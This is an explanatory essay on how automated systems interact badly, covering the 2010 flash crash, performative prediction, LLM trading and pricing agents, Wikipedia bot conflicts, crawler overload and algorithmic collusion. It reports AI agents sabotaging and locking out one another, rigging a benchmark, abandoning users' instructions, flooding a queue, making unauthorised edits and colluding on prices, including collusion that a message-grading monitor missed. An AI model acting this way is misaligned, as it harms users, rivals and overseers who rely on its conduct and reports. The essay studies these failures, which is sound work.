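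At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The E-mini had lost nearly 5 per cent in the previous three and a half minutes, and the mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by about 1,000 points. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had almost returned to their earlier level.

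Individual shares fared worse, and some of the disruption came after the pause. Many small investors had placed *stop-loss* orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and these added to the selling when there were few buyers. Accenture's share price went from $39.98 to one cent and back within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

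Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash. The second-by-second relationship between their trades and price movements was the same as in the three previous days. The 2011 version of *The Flash Crash* concludes that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Their usual behaviour could have this effect because selling quickly as prices fall does little harm when others are ready to buy, but more when they are not.

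### How much did Navinder Sarao contribute?

Five years later, US authorities accused a trader working from his parents' house in London of contributing to the crash. Navinder Sarao had practised *spoofing*, which means giving false signals, such as orders meant to be cancelled, to make automated systems react. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program placed four to six very large sell orders at prices at least three or four steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders with the market, so they stayed visible but almost never resulted in a sale. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and adjusted their prices, and Sarao traded on the resulting price changes.

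On 6 May 2010 the program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but traded only 81 contracts. Its orders were worth between $170 million and a little over $200 million, and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini market. In a settlement with the CFTC, Sarao admitted manipulating the price that day and contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The regulators had already linked such an imbalance to the shortage of buyers. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes a declaration in which Terrence Hendershott, an economist who advised the CFTC, made the same connection.

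Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, tested that link and found it weak. They examined every order in the E-mini market at millisecond intervals, whereas most earlier studies had used only completed trades. Sell orders piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the current one. On the days they studied, imbalances that far out had little or no relation to subsequent price changes. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and think the mutual fund's program and the unsettled market are enough to explain it.

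The timing also counts against a large role for Sarao. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, and the steep fall began a minute or two later. Those orders could have affected the fall only through traders who had already changed their positions or left the market. Euromoney's *Regulation: 'Hound of Hounslow' loses extradition appeal* reports that, according to the CFTC, he spoofed on the vast majority of about 800 trading days. Those days did not bring a series of such crashes.

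Aldrich and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out Sarao as a cause. Nobody outside the trading firms knows what their programs looked for, and some programs may have treated distant orders as a warning and stopped buying. They also found a possible cause that involved neither Sarao nor the mutual fund. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to arrive late as the crash started. Prices recovered soon after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the system began labelling the reports as late. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the delays may only have been a symptom of frantic trading.

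Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). His plea establishes that he broke the law, but a negotiated admission is poor evidence of how much his trading affected the market. He probably made a fragile market slightly more fragile. The case that the mutual fund's program was the main trigger is much stronger, although the program followed its instructions and broke no rule against deception.

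### Services that retrain on each other's effects

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, but many current services keep learning from new data. If their predictions influence what people do, that data will partly reflect the predictions. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. When there are several such services, each retrains on data that the others have altered. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which extends stability results from one learner to several, gives the example of navigation apps, whose recommendations together determine the commuting times that each app then predicts.

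Suppose two websites publish estimates of house prices, and sellers in a town rely on them enough that each dollar either site adds to its estimate raises sale prices by 60 cents. Each site retrains every month on the latest sales. If one site overestimates by $10,000 while the other stays fixed at the right level, its error falls to $6,000 after a month and $3,600 after two. But if both sites start $10,000 too high and both retrain, sale prices are $12,000 too high, then $14,400, and the error keeps growing. Each model fits its data perfectly at every step, so the usual accuracy check would show nothing wrong.

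When a single learner retrains repeatedly, its model converges if ε is less than α/β, as *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. Each round of retraining then moves the model less than the one before. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, and β measures how strongly a shift in the data pushes on the model during training. α measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, which holds the model in place. For an ordinary squared-error forecast, α and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. A house-price site with a sensitivity of 0.6 meets this condition on its own.

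*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to any number of learners. It combines the corresponding quantities for all the learners into one number, ρ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable set of models, and each round of retraining shrinks the remaining distance to it by at least a fixed factor. The theorem does not prove that retraining fails when ρ is above 1. It is hard to apply in practice because ρ depends on every learner's sensitivity to the others, and competing companies seldom know or share such figures.

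A set of models is stable when each model is the best response to the data that all the models currently produce, so that retraining changes nothing. A stable set need not be a good one, because a company that could foresee how a new model would alter the data might prefer a different model. Narang and colleagues therefore distinguish stable points from *Nash equilibria*, in which no company could do better by changing its model, even after allowing for the effect on the data.

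### Experiments with language-model traders and sellers

Language models may not follow any fixed rule, so researchers have put them into artificial markets to see whether prices settle. Forecasts of a high price push the price down in a negative-feedback market, as when farmers who expect high prices plant more, and push it up in a positive-feedback market. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) compares models with human volunteers in both kinds of market. With people, prices typically reached equilibrium within ten steps under negative feedback but kept fluctuating under positive feedback. Prices showed similarly large swings under positive feedback with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both people and models tended to follow trends in the positive-feedback markets.

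*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a positive-feedback market. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. The market set each price by adding a dividend of 3 to the average forecast and dividing the sum by 1.05, which makes the asset's proper value 60. If all six agents raise their forecasts by one unit, the price rises by only about 0.95, so the market pulls prices back towards 60. A lasting bubble requires agents that expect a rise to continue and forecast well above the last price.

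When all six agents ran on the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. With three other models, the price stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven formed no bubbles but made systematic errors. Agents could not forecast a price above 1,000, but they learned of this limit only when they tried to exceed it. In many of the bubbles, the price rose close to the limit and then crashed.

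The researchers then built a market from six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs. In 12 per cent of the runs, the price was fairly calm for the first 25 periods and became volatile later, so a calm trial period would have been falsely reassuring.

Further runs suggest how this happens. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60 among copies of itself, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini stayed close to 60. When placed among five agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a bubble-forming model, both began at 60, lost earnings, and switched to following the trend. Gemini earned an average of 535.5 points per period against 320.1 for GPT-5 Mini, apparently because it predicted what the other agents would forecast. But Gemini also made the price swings worse, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them, which is some evidence against the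 hope that better models will calm a market.

These agents only made forecasts, and the market was tiny. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) came closer to the conditions of 2010. The researchers first recorded how three models traded a block of 300 shares in different market states. DeepSeek's model often sold after a sharp fall if its shares had already lost money, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did not trade on price changes alone. The researchers then simulated a market of up to 800 agents that followed the recorded behaviour, alongside traders who bought whenever the price dropped below the asset's true value.

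A burst of selling modelled on the 2010 crash lowered the price by 9.2 per cent without any agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents the price fell by 17.3 per cent, and with 800 by 23.7 per cent. A milder sale, which alone lowered the price by 2.6 per cent, became a crash of at least 5 per cent in 32 per cent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94 per cent with 300. The Luna agents added nothing to either fall. The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on how easily trades move the price. The simulated stock was thinly traded, so these figures do not apply to a large company's shares.

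The agents normally decided every four minutes. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead, they sold into the larger fall sooner, which deepened it from 17.3 to 35.9 per cent. Wang and Saxena also gave each agent a stop-loss order at a 3 per cent loss. Each sale then pushed other agents past their own limits, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. When a rule made losing agents stop trading instead of selling, they did not deepen the 2010-style fall.

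In pricing, the main risk is a price that stays too high rather than a crash. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that when language-model agents competed with simple programs that undercut their rivals, the agents soon learned to post high prices for those programs to follow. An undercutting rule like profnath's can't prevent this, because it sets a price just below its rival's, however high that is. When only language-model agents competed, the outcome depended on how their operators had set them up. Some groups came close to the price a monopolist would charge, which raises the question of tacit collusion. Others settled at the competitive level, mostly those whose agents received summaries of past prices and could see what their rivals charged.

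## Services that get in each other's way

In a feedback loop, services amplify each other's output. Services can also waste each other's effort when one undoes what another has just done or takes a resource the other needs. This is called *contention*, and it can happen even if the services' owners want the same thing.

### Paying for a share

Manheim models contention as a bidding contest. Several services bid for shares of a resource whose size stays the same whatever they bid. Each gets a share in proportion to its bid, so a service that bids 3 when the bids total 4 gets three quarters. Each service bids from a limited budget and spends the rest on using its share.

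Suppose two services each have a budget of 12, and a service's output is its share of the resource multiplied by the money it has left. Both aim to maximize their combined output. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource, has 11 left and produces 5.5, for a total of 11.

Now suppose each operator judges its service by that service's own output, which is a proxy metric for the total. If one service raises its bid to 3, it gets three quarters of the resource and produces 9 × 0.75 = 6.75. The other's output falls to 2.75, so it raises its bid too. The bids stop rising at 4 each, where neither service can improve its own output by changing its bid. Each again gets half the resource but has only 8 left to use it with, so each produces 4. The total has fallen from 11 to 8, and both services are worse off even by their own metrics.

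The waste grows with the number of services. Two services each end up bidding a third of their budget, and by the same calculation ten would each bid about 47 per cent.

The proxy metric causes the problem in this example. A service that calculated total output would not raise its bid to 3, because that lowers the total to 9.5. But a shared goal doesn't always prevent contention. In Manheim's account, services may overspend simply because they don't coordinate, and a less capable service can harm its own goal by winning a resource that it then uses badly.

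A program can bid without money, by sending a server requests more often than it needs to or by reserving appointments it may not keep. Manheim cites the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, for the view that people can coordinate only when they anticipate or notice a conflict and can devise a reliable way to resolve it. Operators who don't know about each other's services can't anticipate or notice a conflict between them.

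### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia has a long public record of programs working on the same pages. Volunteers run *bots*, programs that edit from their own accounts to repair links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. An editor *reverts* another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years.

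Over the decade, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. Bots typically took about a month to respond to one another, and some pairs kept undoing each other's edits for years. Most of the conflict was between bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought this was probably because volunteers built and ran their bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

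Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, told the Oxford Internet Institute that the clashes were surprising because the bots were not competing and all worked to improve the encyclopaedia. If the reverts were really fights, this would be large-scale contention. But bots make far more edits than people do, and according to the study, reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) questioned whether the reverts were fights. Both were experienced Wikipedia editors, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 in articles. They sorted the cases by task, using the notes that bots leave with their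 edits, and checked samples by hand.

Tsvetkova's team had told journalists about a case involving the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in its title. A bot called Xqbot then updated an old title to redirect readers straight to the new one. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This appears in the data as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code to do the same chore, and any disagreement was between the two editors over the spacing.

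Repairs to redirects and language links made up 95.8 per cent of the reverts in articles. In 93.9 per cent of cases the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on that article, and half of the reverts undid edits that were at least about two months old. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that genuine conflict made up no more than 4 per cent of the reverts and probably about 0.5 per cent, or roughly 3,000 reverts in 16 years. Newcomb and Mangane later studied four Wikipedia bots in *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* and found some malfunctions but no conflict.

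Tsvetkova's team also found that bots reciprocated reverts more than people did. This can be consistent with the low rate of retaliation, because the two studies counted differently. Tsvetkova's team followed each pair of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair on a single article. Two bots that tidy up after renames could undo each other's edits many times on different articles without contesting any single article.

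The reanalysis is more convincing because it examined what the edits did. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review that Tsvetkova co-wrote, also describes these encounters as mostly routine maintenance or a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners. The original study's large counts are therefore little evidence of conflict, although a few of the encounters were real fights.

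On Wikipedia, FrescoBot shortened links that named the same page twice, and Mathbot put the longer form back when it rebuilt its lists of mathematical topics each day. Both forms look the same to a reader, and the bots made 41 back-and-forth reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages.

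A third fight is the clearest interaction failure, because both bots correctly followed instructions that contradicted each other. Wikipedia's editors had decided to rename a category of video games, and an administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles to the new name. But the administrator forgot to change the page that RussBot consulted, so RussBot moved them back.

People had already resolved every genuine conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. English Wikipedia requires a bot to be approved for a specific task before it may edit articles. Each bot has an operator who must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. The low rate of conflict is therefore evidence about simple programs under supervision, and the open internet has no comparable supervision. Tsvetkova and colleagues also warn about generalising from Wikipedia.

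### Three agents and one codebase

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents incompatible instructions and no procedure for resolving the conflict. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on one Python program. Each had to translate it into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and observed the agents for four hours at a time. They based the set-up on behaviour they had seen in real use.

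With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Their goals did conflict, since the program could end up in only one language, but any of the agents could have stopped and asked a person which language to use.

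The researchers sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest remained unsettled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

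Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace. The final count leaves out these earlier lockouts, so it may make more capable models look more cooperative than they were. Anthropic concludes that skill at tasks does not guarantee cooperation, and that a more capable agent can take forceful action more quickly. On a live system, even a temporary lockout could interrupt service for users.

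A truce may not serve the users well either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although those users might have chosen their languages for reasons other than performance.

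Another Anthropic experiment shows that agents can avoid conflicts without cooperating much. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository, and the game was bad whichever model they ran on. When 80 agents ran on Opus 4.6, they proposed 980 sets of changes, but few entered the main version. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files.

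Copies of one model may predict each other's reasoning and agree on terms more easily than services from different companies can, so the 98 per cent figure may not hold for a mixed group. The damage might also differ, because the agents needed administrator rights on the same machine to lock each other out, and separate companies' services seldom have them. But those services may also have nowhere to leave a message proposing a truce. The findings apply most directly to a business that lets several suppliers' agents change the same code or records.

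### Flooding a queue

Anthropic's job-queue experiment is close to Manheim's bidding model, with requests in place of money. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that sent the system 30 requests a second to take their jobs. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Repeating a request takes an agent almost no effort and may get its job in ahead of others. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

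The owner of the queue can act more directly. It could give each agent a turn in rotation, so that extra requests bring no advantage, or charge for extra requests, much as Huang and colleagues charged agents for moving one another up a queue. Both methods require the owner to know who is making each request, which is easy in a laboratory but often difficult on a public website.

### Crawlers and public websites

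AI companies use *crawlers*, programs that fetch web pages automatically, to collect training material and current information. In April 2025, The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, published Wikimedia Foundation figures showing that the bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting images for AI models. Bots generated 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic.

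A crawler's request tends to use more computing resources than a person's. According to its slides, Wikimedia stores copies of popular pages in regional centres, which can serve many human readers with few resources. Crawlers visit any address they find, including pages that few people read, so more of their requests have to go to a main data centre. Their steady load also uses up capacity that Wikimedia keeps for surges in human interest, like the one on 8 May 2025, when the Vatican announced Pope Leo XIV's election.

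Each company has a sensible reason to fetch the pages, but when ten companies do so, the site has to serve the same material ten times. Much of this is avoidable for Wikipedia's text, because Wikimedia publishes complete copies of its databases, which Geiger and Halfaker used for their study. Those copies are less useful to a company that wants images or the latest version of a page.

The most serious recent case involved the Wikidata Query Service, which lets researchers and software developers search Wikimedia's database of facts. In October 2026, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of automated requests and had made hundreds of thousands of queries to this service, and that the traffic may have contributed to an outage in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's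 *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

"May have contributed" is a weak claim, and an engineers' ticket from 7 May shows why the cause of such trouble is hard to establish. Wikimedia's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) records that engineers first blamed a group of crawlers for overloading the query service. Limiting the crawlers' requests reduced timeouts, but the data at one of the two main centres kept falling further behind. The ticket may concern a different incident from the outage that Wikimedia linked to OpenAI.

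If one company's agents can overload a service by themselves, the failure is closer to a single-system failure than to many systems competing for the service. Limiting those agents' requests would prevent it. But other people's programs still lose access, and their operators can't tell whose traffic is responsible. The agents also made unauthorised edits, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), so they bypassed the approval system that had kept conflict between Wikipedia's bots rare.

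Smaller sites face similar traffic with fewer staff. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Montti (2026), in *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?*, describes a 300 per cent surge in automated traffic that brings site owners no new revenue. The number of requests only roughly indicates the load on a server, because sending a stored copy takes much less work than building a page. Owners can limit request rates, block crawlers or set traps for them, but these measures take work, and strict limits may also shut out useful programs.

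### Bug reports that volunteers must check

Human attention can also become the scarce resource. Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies rely on, including curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. Anyone can report a security flaw in curl, and for several years the project paid rewards for reports of real flaws. Language models made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist.

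Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that about 20 per cent of that year's security reports were worthless machine-written text, and that only about 5 per cent of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person team typically spent between half an hour and three hours each on a report. Even if only three people spent half an hour each, the team would work 30 hours for every real vulnerability it found. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, which removed one reason to send in speculative reports.

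Better models reduce the number of false reports but can add to the volunteers' workload. In April 2026 Stenberg said that a flood of reports, many of them good, had largely replaced the worthless ones and took up hours of each day. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents running on Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects and found 266 vulnerabilities that a separate agent judged to be new and valid. Maintainers still have to understand each flaw, fix it and check that the fix breaks nothing else. If several companies run searches like this at once, the same few people will have to handle all the reports, and they may work through many minor flaws before they reach a dangerous one.

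## Services that behave alike

Part of the trouble in Anthropic's job queue was that every agent came up with the same tactic. Similar behaviour can also do harm when services aren't competing for a resource. Customers pay more if no seller's pricing program ever undercuts the others, and a good applicant may not find work anywhere if every employer's screening program makes the same mistake.

*Tacit collusion* means sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so in most countries sellers whose programs reach high prices independently have not broken the law.

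### How a program can learn not to undercut

Suppose two shops sell the same product and each sets a high or a low price every day. Each earns 10 if both charge the high price and 5 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. On any day, the low price pays better whatever the other shop does, so shops that considered only that day's profit would both charge it.

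Now suppose that one shop's program copies whatever the other shop charged the day before. If the other shop undercuts it once and then returns to the high price, it earns 15 on the first day and 2 on the second, for a total of 17 instead of the 20 it would have earned by keeping the high price. If it stays at the low price, it earns 15 on the first day and 5 a day after that, so by the third day it has earned 25 instead of 30.

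A program can discover this without any understanding of markets. *Q-learning*, a standard method of learning by trial and error, uses a table with one entry for each price the program could charge in each situation. Here the situation is yesterday's pair of prices. Each entry estimates the total profit that will follow from a choice, and the program updates one entry a day:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow)

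α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much tomorrow's profit counts compared with today's. If δ is 0.9, charging the high price forever is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Undercutting once and then going back is worth 15 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 100 = 97.8. After enough trials, the entry for undercutting settles near 97.8, below the 100 for the high price, and the program stops undercutting. In this game, keeping the high price is worth more than undercutting whenever δ is above 0.625.

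The example assumes that one shop already punishes price cuts. When both programs are still learning, each faces a rival whose behaviour keeps changing, and no general theorem guarantees that their behaviour will stabilise.

### Learning programs in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two such learners. Each Q-learning program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing at random and gradually shifted to the prices they estimated to be best. The competitive price in this market was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.92.

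Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the competitive level, to 100 per cent, the monopoly level. The programs' profits reached between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. With the settings the team studied most closely, profits reached 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

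High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices is profitable. The team therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. The other program lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases.

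A further test supports this reading. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that later punishment hardly counted, the profit measure dropped to 16 per cent. The coarse set of available prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. So the programs were able to price competitively, and did when retaliation had little weight.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no published list of the stations that used it. The team therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this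 test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations whose margins were about to rise anyway might have been more likely to buy the software, so a simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters often helped to pay. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the final results. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, and the effect was much stronger for stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all of them had adopted than where none had.

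Most tellingly, an early draft by Assad and her co-authors found no change in margins when one of two stations adopted the software, and a rise of 28 per cent when both did. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version with the same pattern. If the software only predicted demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. Clark and Ershov also report that, where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations.

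One weakness of the method is that a brand that promoted the software may have changed other things at the same time. The data also don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same program. Harrington notes that many German stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. If rivals let the same vendor set their prices, its software could coordinate them directly, without any program having to learn about punishment. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in more than 20 US lawsuits alleged similar coordination through RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

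### Language models as sellers

Language models enter a market without having been trained in it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was a program.

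Within 300 periods, prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version included a warning against actions that would "undermine profitability", and the other included a note that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. The first led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Even without being told, the agents with the first version answered in all 20 trials, when asked, that a lower price sells more. A shop owner could easily choose either wording without expecting it to affect competition.

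To find out what kept prices up, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, while sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices, but these effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

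When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. This result fits less well with the idea that the agents weigh up future punishment, because impatience should in theory weaken collusion, as it did with the Q-learning programs. The agents may have ignored the instruction, or training may have given them a tendency to avoid price cuts. The tendency persisted after a change of model, with agents running on GPT-5.2 charging an average of 1.79 in February 2026.

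Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents in a similar pricing game. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. But identical prices are ambiguous, because strong competition also drives sellers of identical goods to a single price, close to cost, and Anthropic's account gives no price levels for these runs.

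Sellers can also avoid competing by specialising. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which agents chose how much of several products to supply. The agents divided the market among themselves.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion among agents that were meant to cooperate on tasks such as hospital transfers and meeting schedules. The researchers gave two members of each team a channel that the rest couldn't read, and repeated this with 19 models. With 11 of the models, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates without being told to collude. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce some advantage in about half of them. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the pair gained an advantage with 15 of the models.

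A language model also graded the agents' messages for signs of collusion. Its scores rose by at least one point out of five for 15 models with the instruction, but for only two without it. Some agents wrote plans to collude but then acted cooperatively, while others gained an advantage with messages that looked innocent. An auditor who checks only the messages or only the results will therefore miss some cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

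### Would real sellers' programs collude?

The oldest objection is that the programs learn too slowly. With middling settings, those built by Calvano and colleagues took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that a company could train its program in a simulation before using it.

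Their own results limit the second reply. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of what each program had learned applied only to its old partner. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though to a somewhat lower level. The objection is weaker for language models, because they raise prices within a few hundred periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that they also work from ordinary written instructions, which makes them plausible pricing tools.

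Calvano and colleagues concede that programs of the same type may find it easier to coordinate. Fish and colleagues partly tested this by giving two GPT-4 agents different instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent given the hint about undercutting charged less and earned more. A seller would therefore have a reason to switch to the more aggressive wording, which would lower prices somewhat. The experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Anthropic don't settle the harder case, in which sellers use models from different companies.

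Simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit measure fell below 60 per cent and many price cuts became profitable. They didn't test lasting changes in one seller's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut was a breach or a response to cheaper supplies. The evidence from the German stations best answers this objection, because their costs and competitors changed. But the researchers couldn't inspect the stations' software, so they couldn't directly observe what produced the higher margins.

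### Ten employers with one screen

In a *monoculture*, many services rely on the same model or data, so they tend to make the same errors. Suppose ten employers each use a program that rejects 10 per cent of good candidates. If the programs' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same program, the chance is one in ten.

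In either case, a good candidate is wrongly rejected once on average. An employer auditing its own program finds the same 10 per cent error rate, so only someone comparing decisions across employers would notice the difference.

Buying from different vendors may help less than expected, because many vendors build on a *base model* that another company trained. Suppose a shared base model causes half of each program's errors, so that all ten programs reject the same 5 per cent of good candidates, and the other half are independent. The chance that all ten reject a good candidate then falls only from one in ten to one in twenty. Even if the base model caused just 1 per cent of each program's errors, all ten would reject one good candidate in a thousand, ten million times the figure for independent errors.

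Employers can also be worse off when they use the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. They proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is an algorithm that both firms will choose even though both would do better if neither used it.

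In a small example with this property, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order, while the algorithm ranks them correctly 53 per cent of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 63.54 | 63.10 |
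| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.73 | 63.25 |

The algorithm is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each gets 63.25 instead of the 63.54 it could have had. The drop comes from the firm that hires second, which has to take the runner-up when the list is shared. A fresh ranking would give it another chance to spot a good candidate the first firm overlooked.

The loss in this example is under half a per cent, and later work suggests that such losses stay moderate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in this general kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms do much better using the ranking strategically than simply following it. Both results concern totals across the market, so they do not measure the harm to an individual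 applicant whom every firm rejects.

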